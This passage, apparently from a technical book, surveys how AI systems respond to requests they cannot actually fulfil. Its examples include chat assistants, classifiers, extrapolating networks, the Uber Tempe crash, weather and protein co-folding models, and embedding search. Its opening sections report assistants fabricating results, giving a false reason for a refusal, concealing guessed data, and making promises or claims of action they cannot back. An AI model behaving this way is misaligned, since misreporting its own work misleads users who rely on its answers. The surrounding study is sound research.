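Steering is a visible substitution, because a user who wanted a number can see that they have received a program. One user rejected this kind of substitution and asked for a plot in the chat window, not a script. Fabrication hides the substitution. An attempt that doesn't mention limits may well give the right answer, especially for simple sums or short programs, but the user can't tell whether the assistant calculated the result or produced a plausible one.

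Explicit refusals appeared in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7 per cent). O'Brien and colleagues counted them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so the figure leaves out less direct warnings. Refusals were much more common for images and other non-text output (62.9 per cent) than for web pages (25.3 per cent) or mathematics (25.9 per cent). The researchers suggest this is because a text-only assistant can invent a summary of a web page much more easily than it can fake a picture.

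People who asked for pictures also seem to have learned more from the response than people who assumed web access. Of the users who assumed web access, 18 per cent did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who wanted non-text output asked again. But some of those 62 may have stopped using the website. The study also excluded requests for plots where the user seemed content with code, which raises the share of refusals among the remaining requests. The logs also cannot show whether a user believed the assistant could open a link or was testing it.

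A refusal can also give the wrong reason. In one conversation, the assistant declined to extract data from a website, saying that doing so was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when in fact it had no web access. The user could reasonably conclude that it could read a different site.

Even when a program reports an error, the assistant may misinterpret it. One user supplied a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant could not open the link, so it guessed that the data had columns called Month, Day and Hour. These columns did not exist, and the program stopped with an error that identified the problem. When the user reported the error, the assistant advised them to check that the dataset had loaded correctly, without mentioning that it had guessed the column names.

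### Promises that the assistant cannot keep

The false reminder in WildChat is an example of a wider problem that Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Empty Commitments*. An *empty commitment* is a promise of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or software can carry out. For example, an assistant that runs only when the user sends a message cannot remind anyone at nine o'clock tomorrow. Anyone who knows how the assistant is set up can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the assistant makes it.

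The researchers also counted two related failures. In one, the assistant claims to have done something it has not done. In the other, it has a suitable tool and promises to act, but never calls the tool.

The main experiment used 293 requests to be reminded, to be told when something happened, to receive a call back, to have something delivered later, or to have the assistant remember a fact for next time. The researchers sent each request to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in five set-ups. One set-up had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three had the basic tools plus one other ability: scheduling, memory, or passing a case to human staff. They ran each set-up with and without a short statement of what the assistant could do between messages, and with the model acting as either a general assistant or a utility company's support agent, for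 a total of 23,440 responses.

The general assistant, when given no tools and no statement of its limits, failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. It promised to do something it could not do in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have acted in 8.7 per cent. In another 41.2 per cent, it said it could not do the task or explained how users could arrange it themselves. The models could therefore decline, but did so inconsistently.

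Adding a scheduling tool to the basic tools reduced failures from 32.8 to 14.8 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved requests that a scheduler can't fulfil, such as remembering a fact for a later conversation. But the model sometimes had the right tool and did not use it. Excluding replies that mainly asked for details, it never made a tool call for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed one.

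The researchers then tried three remedies. They stated the assistant's limits as plain facts, explicitly told it to call the right tool or say that it could not help, and had a second program check each reply and return faulty ones to the model for rewriting. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | False abstentions with a scheduler |
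|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Giving instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the limits nearly halved failures when the assistant had no tools, but had no measurable effect when the assistant had a scheduler. Explicit instructions made the models decline more reminders that they could have set. Rewriting the reply did better on both measures, but it only removes the false promise. A user who could have had a reminder still does not get one.

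The 45.9 per cent figure depends partly on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and these failed 51.7 per cent of the time across both roles, compared with 26.2 per cent for requests adapted from real voice commands. The automatic checker also marked some replies as failures that human annotators considered acceptable. Allowing for every such disagreement, Tang and colleagues put the rate at at least 31.5 per cent. Empty promises were much rarer in the ordinary conversations in WildChat, because few users asked for anything to happen later. After a human check of the promises found there, the researchers estimated about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies.

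A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 per cent of responses when it had no tools, and in 1.7 per cent once the researchers stated its limits. It never falsely claimed to have acted. With a scheduler, it often asked for details before acting, and only 1.2 per cent of its promises lacked the necessary call. The same model was the judge throughout the study, so here it graded its own replies.

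## Classifiers and numerical predictors outside their training data

### Why a classifier has to choose

A classifier cannot report that it is unable to answer. Softmax divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog", so the pet classifier has to label the airplane as one or the other. An assistant built on a language model can write that it is unable to do something, although it often fails to.

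Nothing in the training pushes the network to give the airplane about 50 per cent for each label. For each training photograph, the software computes a *loss*, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. A photograph of a cat that gets 0.95 for "cat" has a loss of 0.05, and one that gets 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Since every training photograph shows a cat or a dog, the loss doesn't depend on what the network would do with an airplane.

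The problem begins before the network computes its final scores. A network first turns an image into *features*, numbers that its last layer combines into logits, and training favours features that separate the listed classes. Li and colleagues, who gave the airplane example, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats' because training had not required the network to distinguish the two animals. Any later step that uses only those features is unlikely to detect that a dog belongs to none of the listed classes.

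### Requests that match no intent

Many voice assistants and customer-service programs use an *intent classifier*, which assigns each user request to one of a fixed list of actions. For example, it assigns "What's my balance?" to the action that gives the account balance. A request that fits none of the actions is *out of scope*, and a classifier without a label for such requests will trigger one of the actions anyway.

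Early test collections did not reveal this problem because every request in them fit one of the available labels. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection with 150 intents in ten subject areas, plus requests that fit none of the intents. The classifiers of the time handled the supported requests well but struggled to recognise the unsupported ones.

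The collection, now called CLINC150, is still in use. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) used it to compare two trained classifiers with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model that received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope". One classifier relied on word frequencies. The other was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained on the labelled requests. Both classifiers also learned from some examples labelled "out of scope".

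| System | Supported requests given the right intent | Out-of-scope requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 90.7% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa matched 419 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests to an action that the user had not asked for, so adding an "other" label had helped only partly. Claude missed 144. Judging by the published scores, however, Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests as out of scope, while RoBERTa rejected about a dozen. Claude was also slower, with a typical response time of 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

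In another experiment, Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps, trained RoBERTa on the first app's 75 and tested it on both. It scored 96.8 per cent on the first app and zero on the second. Claude, given the list of intents for the app being tested, scored about 94 per cent on each. Any classifier limited to the first app's labels would score zero on the second, because it could not output the correct labels. The same problem arises when a company adds features to a product and keeps the old classifier, which then assigns every request for a new feature to an old one.

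Rodrigues works for a voice-AI company, and the comparison includes only one large language model. Other researchers reported the opposite ranking in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025). Classifiers based on BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, did best overall on out-of-scope requests but worst on supported ones. The large language models improved when the researchers gave them a shorter list of intents. The conversations in that study often fitted more than one intent, which may explain part of the difference.

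### Why confidence can rise with distance

Softmax forces a classifier to choose among its classes, but its confidence in that choice depends on how the logits behave away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common type, approaches 100 per cent as the input moves farther away in almost any direction.

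The networks in question are built from *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network therefore reduces to one linear formula,

$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

in which each label has its own row of $V$ and its own entry in $a$. When a unit switches on or off, the formula changes. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into regions with a formula for each. The number of regions is finite, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

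Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward from zero along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to one that it has left. Since there are only finitely many, it must eventually enter a region and stay there. From that point, the logits of labels 1 and 2 differ by

$$\alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their rows of $V$. The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two labels, the confidence in label 1 is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is this difference. In the simplest case, $g = \alpha$:

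| $\alpha$ | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Suppose a classifier of this simple kind was trained on blood glucose in millimoles per litre, and a clerk enters a patient's value in milligrams per decilitre. The number is 18 times too large. If the correct entry would have given a confidence of 0.73, the classifier now gives more than 0.9999999, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a doctor does not send this one.

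Hein and colleagues point out that neither such a rule nor *temperature scaling* can help. Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant. If the constant is 10, confidence drops to 0.73 for the input at $\alpha = 10$, but it is 0.99995 for the input at $\alpha = 100$.

The proof requires that no two labels have identical rows of $V$ in the final region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine an exception in a normally trained network. More importantly, the proof requires that the input can grow without limit. Laboratory values and sums of money can come close to that, but a pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. It also gives no general distance at which the confidence becomes high. When a classifier labels an airplane as a cat with 95 per cent confidence, the overlap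 of features that Li and colleagues describe is a more likely cause.

In a *radial basis function* network, by contrast, each training example contributes to the logits by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each of $K$ labels a probability of about $1/K$. A program that still reports the highest-scoring label gives the user an arbitrary answer, but with low confidence. Hein and colleagues wrote that obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks was an important open problem. They trained image classifiers to give every label equal probability on random noise, which lowered confidence on many unfamiliar images without harming accuracy on familiar ones.

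### Predicting a number beyond the data

The form of a model that predicts a number limits what it can output, even though it has no fixed list of labels. Suppose four models learn $y = x^2$ from the integers 0 to 10, where $y$ runs from 0 to 100. They then have to predict $y$ at $x = 15$, where the correct value is 225.

| Model | Prediction | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | Copies the value at the closest training point, $x = 10$ |
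| Fully grown decision tree | 100 | Puts every $x$ above 9.5 in the same group as 10 |
| Last straight piece, continued | 195 | Rises by 19 per step, as between 9 and 10, so $100 + 5 \times 19$ |
| Gaussian process | About 0 | Returns to the value assumed before it had any data |

In the notation used for the scanner, the nearest neighbour replaces $r = 15$ with $\pi(r) = 10$ and returns $10^2 = 100$, which is the correct answer for 10. It would also return 100 for $r = 1{,}000$. The tree does the same thing by a different method. The straight line takes account of the rise in $y$ and is fairly accurate close to the data, giving 119 instead of 121 at $x = 11$. But it is 13 per cent too low at $x = 15$, and at $x = 100$ it gives 1,810 instead of 10,000.

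A *Gaussian process* starts from a prior, which is an expected value and a spread for $y$ before any data arrive. Each training point then pulls the prediction towards its own value, less strongly the farther away it is. In a common version, the correlation between two points at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is the *length scale*. With $\ell = 1$, the correlation between 15 and 10 is about 0.000004, so the data have almost no influence at 15. The prediction there returns to the prior mean, here zero, and the error bar widens to the full prior spread.

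The Gaussian process makes the worst prediction of the four, but the other three, in their basic forms, give no sign that 15 is outside the training range while 5.5, for example, is inside it. The width of the error bar still depends on the modeller's assumptions. If the prior standard deviation is 48, the typical size of the training values, the 95 per cent range at 15 is about −94 to 94, which doesn't include the true value, 225. The wide range is a sign that 15 is far from the training data, but a poor guide to where the true value lies.

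Neural networks with ReLU units make nearly linear predictions outside their training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained many of these networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside that range. The lines fitted with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in every case, so the networks failed to continue quadratics, cosines and square roots. The argument from regions implies only that a network becomes linear eventually, but Xu and colleagues found that it usually does so close to the data. They also proved how quickly this happens for an idealised two-layer network of unlimited width.

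The networks did extrapolate linear functions correctly if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or allowed only positive values of some inputs, the networks extrapolated even linear functions incorrectly. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features never occur.

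A modeller who knows the shape of the function can build it into the network. Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input, and a two-layer network then extended quadratics correctly. A four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a model is right outside its training data only if it computes the same kind of relation that produced the data. More examples from inside the training range don't supply that relation. When small ReLU networks were trained on $x^2$ with 150 examples instead of 5, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The additional data mainly helped the networks place the joints between their straight pieces.

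The thesis sets a strict standard, since 119 instead of 121 would be good enough for many purposes, but it identifies a weakness in warnings based on distance from the training data. Somebody who recognises the rule $y = x^2$ knows the answer at 15 exactly, while the Gaussian process treats it as unknown. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave pattern whose ripples change with distance from the centre. Given the right type of formula, the training data determined the answers to 56.3 per cent of the distant test questions. Distance-based methods rated those questions the most uncertain, and groups of neural networks gave confident but wrong answers to them.

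### Whether models ever interpolate

People often summarise results like these by saying that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. In the example above, predicting at 5.5 is interpolation because 5.5 lies between training points, while predicting at 15 is extrapolation. With more input variables, "between" usually means inside the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points.

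Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by that definition, models with more than about 100 inputs almost never interpolate, because new examples almost always fall outside the hull, even if they come from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the geometric reason, which is that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a ball of $d$ dimensions, the share of the volume within the outermost 1 per cent of the radius is $1 - 0.99^d$. That is 2 per cent for a disc, 63 per cent for $d = 100$ and more than 99.99 per cent for $d = 1{,}000$. The hull of a limited sample leaves out most of the space near the boundary, where most new points lie.

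If this is right, an image classifier extrapolates whenever it correctly labels an ordinary new photograph of a cat, so extrapolation cannot explain why it fails on an airplane. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly concludes that checking whether a point is inside the hull is useless once there are more dimensions than training examples, because the hull then contains almost no new points. A training set of a thousand photographs with a million pixels each has far more dimensions than examples.

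*Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the convex hull of the training data but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". That qualification is compatible with the everyday use of "interpolate", in which a model interpolates when new cases resemble the ones it learned from. The dispute is largely about definition, and being inside the hull is a poor test of whether a model supports a request. The hull excludes nearly every ordinary photograph, yet it includes the average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph from the training set, a double exposure that neither label fits. A model's support for a request depends on whether the relation it learned still holds for the new input, which cannot be determined from geometry alone.

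### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label to predict where the object would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

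| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
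| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road. But the system kept discarding those earlier positions and predicting her path from the typical behaviour of something else. None of its predictions put her in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before the crash.

The system had a pedestrian category but never applied it to her. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks. It also notes that the system might have predicted such a crossing from her observed speed if it had continuously labelled her as a pedestrian.

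The system could label an object "other" when it had not identified it, so a forced choice among known labels doesn't fully explain the crash. The next stage of the software then treated the unidentified object as stationary. An extra label for unfamiliar things protects people only if the program that receives it responds cautiously.

Several other safeguards also failed. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber's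 system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This prevents the loss of information even when the classifier is wrong.

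### Storms unlike those in the record

Conventional weather models calculate the atmosphere's behaviour from physical equations, while AI weather models learn it from decades of past weather. When a storm is stronger than any in the training data, AI models might predict a weaker, more familiar one, much as the decision tree gives 100 for every large $x$.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record may not contain one. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites both among evaluations that found substantial shortcomings and raised the concern that AI models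 succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data.

A storm's path can be unusual, as well as its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an early AI weather model from China, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks more accurately than conventional models overall, but less accurately for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. An average over all cyclones would have hidden this weakness, because sudden turns are rare.

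Newer models do well on cyclones as a group. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. Unlike Pangu-Weather, these models give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. The two tested in operational form outperformed a leading physics-based system, by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. AI models can therefore forecast severe storms, but most of the 178 cyclones presumably resembled earlier ones, so good results on them reveal little about how well a model would forecast a storm without precedent. To judge that, a forecaster needs a separate test on rare cases or a physical model to compare with.

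### A ligand that stays after its binding site is gone

Many drugs work as *ligands*, molecules that attach to a particular pocket on a protein. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position without being told where the pocket was, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method.

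Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models on pockets that no longer suited the ligand. They used the human protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged parts of the pocket help to hold it. They tried three different sets of replacements for all eleven amino acids that touch ATP. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket.

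| Change to the pocket | Simulated probability that ATP stays | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | All four kept ATP in the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | Two kept ATP entirely inside, and the others moved it but stayed near the pocket |
| Amino acids with dissimilar size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP remained in the original pocket |

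The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP stayed bound 42 per cent of the time in the simulation. The other two changes left no room for ATP, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. In effect, the models predicted structures for the original protein.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The researchers repeated the experiment with MEK1, using a protein–ligand combination that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four again left the ligand almost where it was, and the fourth had not placed it correctly even in the unaltered protein. The researchers then used AlphaFold 3 to test all three changes on 285 protein–ligand pairs. After each change, more than half of the ligands that the model had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

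Masters and colleagues suggest a cause that closely resembles silent substitution. Most of these models search databases for related sequences and known structures, and use the results as input along with the protein's own sequence. Changing eleven amino acids in a long protein probably leaves the search results the same, so the model receives much of the same information for the altered protein as for the original. The scanner similarly used one stored patch for two different digits.

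The models' confidence scores were little help in detecting these errors. Among predictions that AlphaFold 3 rated above 80 out of 100, the ligand was in its original position in 78 per cent of the unaltered proteins and in 42 to 52 per cent of the altered ones. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a related case in which mutations that should have repelled ATP did not change its predicted position or greatly change the confidence score. Researchers who use these models to rank new protein designs could therefore select ones that don't bind anything.

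Replacing eleven amino acids at once is an extreme test unlike most users' requests, but there is evidence of the same weakness on natural proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depended strongly on how similar a protein and its ligand were to the training data, on every measure of success used.

The models responded to some changes. Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to a sugar, one at a time, which should gradually stop it from binding. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out of its pocket step by step. Another model, Chai-1, removed it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the right response, although in their own simulation the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81 per cent of the time. When they replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part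 of the molecule away, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom barely moved it.

Masters and colleagues recommend checking predictions with independent methods, beginning with simple ones such as counting overlapping atoms. Counting overlaps would have exposed several of the structures with bulky amino acids in the pocket, but not those with positively charged versions of ATP, for which all four models produced structures without overlaps. Only the slower physical simulations showed that those molecules would not stay in the pocket.

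## Search that returns the nearest match

### From the query to the top results

A search engine chooses among far more items than a classifier with 150 labels, but its collection can still lack what the user wants. Many engines then return the closest match.

A search engine turns the user's query into a *representation*, which is either a list of the query's words or an embedding. It scores the stored documents against that representation and returns the $k$ documents with the best scores, where the developer sets $k$. Elastic's *k-nearest neighbor (kNN) search*, a guide to the widely used search engine Elasticsearch, describes scoring and selection for a collection split into several parts. The engine picks the $k$ nearest items in each part and merges these lists into the final top $k$.

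The guide's sample code stores pictures as lists of three numbers: a moose family at (1, 5, −20), an alpine lake at (42, 8, −15) and a full moon at (15, 11, 23). The sample query is (−5, 9, −12). The moose family is 10.8 units away, the moon 40.4 and the lake 47.1, so with $k = 1$ and only these pictures in the collection, the engine returns the moose family. If every number in the query were 100 times larger, the engine would still return the moose family, although it would be about 1,563 units away and the other two slightly farther. With $k = 3$, the engine would return all three pictures for any query.

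Elastic warns in its documentation that this kind of search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors", even if they are far away. Filters make distant matches more likely. If a shop's search considers only items in stock and none of them is relevant, the engine fills the list with irrelevant ones. Developers can set a minimum similarity, but the setting is optional. The engine also gives each result a score that can indicate a poor match, but users don't see it if the application displays only titles.

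### Matching words

The older way to score documents is to look for words they share with the query. Suppose a user searches for "hotels without parking" and the collection contains two pages, "hotels with parking" and "car-free inn". A simple score is the fraction of the query's words that appear on the page. "Hotels with parking" contains two of the three and scores 2/3. "Car-free inn" contains none and scores 0, although it is probably what the user wants. A page about "hotels with parking but without breakfast" would contain all three words and score 1, even though its hotels have parking.

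Most engines that match words use a refinement called *BM25*, which dates from the 1990s. It adds up a contribution from each query word $t$ that appears in document $d$:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. The constants are often $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$. The weight $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rare words. In a common version,

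$$\mathrm{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ the number that contain the word.

Suppose there are 1,000 pages, of which 500 contain "hotels" and 200 contain "parking". The words' weights are 0.69 and 1.61, respectively. On a page of average length that uses each word once, the fraction in the first formula equals 1, so "hotels with parking" scores 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30, and so does a page of the same length about "hotels that have no parking". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so ten uses of "parking" count about twice as much as one. "Car-free inn" still scores 0.

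BM25 has one advantage when the collection has nothing suitable. A document that shares no words with the query scores zero, and engines normally leave it out. *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Rossi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this limits the number of results, whereas embedding search has no natural stopping point. If the collection held only the car-free inn, the user would get an empty page. That would be the wrong answer, but the user could see that the search had failed and try other words.

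### Matching meanings

Embedding search can connect "car-free inn" with a query that shares none of its words. One model turns the query into a vector $q$ and each document into a vector $d$, and the engine usually compares them by *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between the query vector and a document vector is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The engine computes the document vectors in advance, so it can search a large collection quickly. But it has to reduce each document to one list of numbers before anyone has asked a question about it.

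"Hotels with parking" and "hotels without parking" are about the same subject and differ by one word, so an embedding model may place them close together. *NevIR* tests whether search systems can tell apart texts that differ only in a negation. Each case has two such documents, such as one about a locked box and one about an unlocked box, and a query matching each document. A system passes a case if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking passes 25 per cent of cases. A system that ignores the negation always fails because it ranks the same document first for both queries.

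*NevIR* (2023) found that most kinds of search system did worse than random ranking. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. People pass every case, but TF-IDF, a word-matching method related to BM25, passed 2 per cent. Of the sixteen embedding models, GritLM-7B passed 39 per cent and the rest passed between 6.5 and 22.6 per cent.

Training on similar examples raised one of the embedding models to about 50 per cent on *NevIR* but damaged its ordinary search results. When training stopped at a compromise between the two, the model scored about one percentage point lower on negation but 0.20 instead of 0.06 on a standard test of web questions. Its improvement on *NevIR* did not carry over to queries that exclude something.

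Those queries come from *ExcluIR* (2024), a collection of 3,452 checked by hand. In one, the user wants the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) tested four embedding models on the queries. The excluded document appeared in the top five results for 73 to 89 per cent of queries, depending on the model, and the right document appeared there for about 94 per cent. Naming something to exclude it makes the query more similar to documents about it. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) found the same effect in searches for sound recordings, where adding "without a female voice" to "male speech" worsened the results of all four models tested.

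Kim and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining anything. A language model extracts the excluded part of the query, and the engine subtracts a penalty for similarity to it:

$$\mathrm{score}(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,q_{\text{excluded}}).$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, one OpenAI model returned the excluded document in the top five for 54 per cent of queries instead of 89 per cent, and found almost as many right documents as before. With $\beta = 1$, the excluded document almost disappeared, but the share of right documents found fell to between 78 and 84 per cent. Some of the lost documents, such as a film page that listed an excluded actor, mentioned the excluded thing only in passing. The hotel query would probably lose right documents too, because a page that says "we have no parking" is similar to the excluded word "parking".

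Negation in the documents also causes trouble. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated evidence to six collections and measured how much relevant material the top 20 results still covered. By one of its two measures, two embedding models lost more coverage than BM25 on every collection.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen of them on 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, here 20 and 5 per cent. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74 per cent on numbers such as 0.8, but on four-digit numbers the models as a group did no better than chance. *TabEmbed* (2026) also found that scores from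 Qwen3-Embedding, a widely used model, often barely tracked whether a value met a condition such as "greater than 500". A model trained on tables did much better. A traveller who asks an embedding search for rooms under €100 therefore has little assurance that the price affects the ranking.

### Combinations that an embedding cannot return

Better training might fix some of these faults, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) identifies a limit that training cannot remove. A search engine that uses embeddings with a fixed number of dimensions cannot return every possible combination of documents if it has to separate relevant from irrelevant results by a clear margin.

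Suppose a collection has $n$ documents, and every set of $k$ documents must have a query that ranks those $k$ first. All vectors have length 1. Each document in the set must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than each document outside it, where $\gamma > 0$.

Take two different sets, $A$ and $B$, with query vectors $u_A$ and $u_B$. Some document $v_i$ is in $A$ but not $B$, and some document $v_j$ is in $B$ but not $A$. The margin requires

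$$u_A\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 2\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad u_B\cdot(v_j-v_i)\ge 2\gamma.$$

Adding these gives $(u_A-u_B)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so $u_A$ and $u_B$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Now draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query vector. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the large ball has $\left((1+\gamma)/\gamma\right)^d$ times the volume of a small one, which limits how many small balls there can be. Since every set needs its own,

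$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, which the researchers consider typical, embeddings for a collection of one million documents need at least 425 dimensions to return every possible set of 100 documents, and 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. For ten million documents and sets of 1,000, the minimum is 4,257. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

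In the scanner notation, $S$ contains the result sets that the engine can return for some query vector. If the right set is not in $S$, the engine returns a different set, which still looks complete.

The argument depends on the margin. Without it, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, although the vectors may then need unlimited numerical precision. It is also unclear how often people need the missing combinations, because real queries pick out only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Weller and colleagues reply that a query can join almost any documents with a word like "or", as in a request for novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand, and that automated agents increasingly send queries with many conditions. Weller and colleagues cannot predict which kinds of request will fail.

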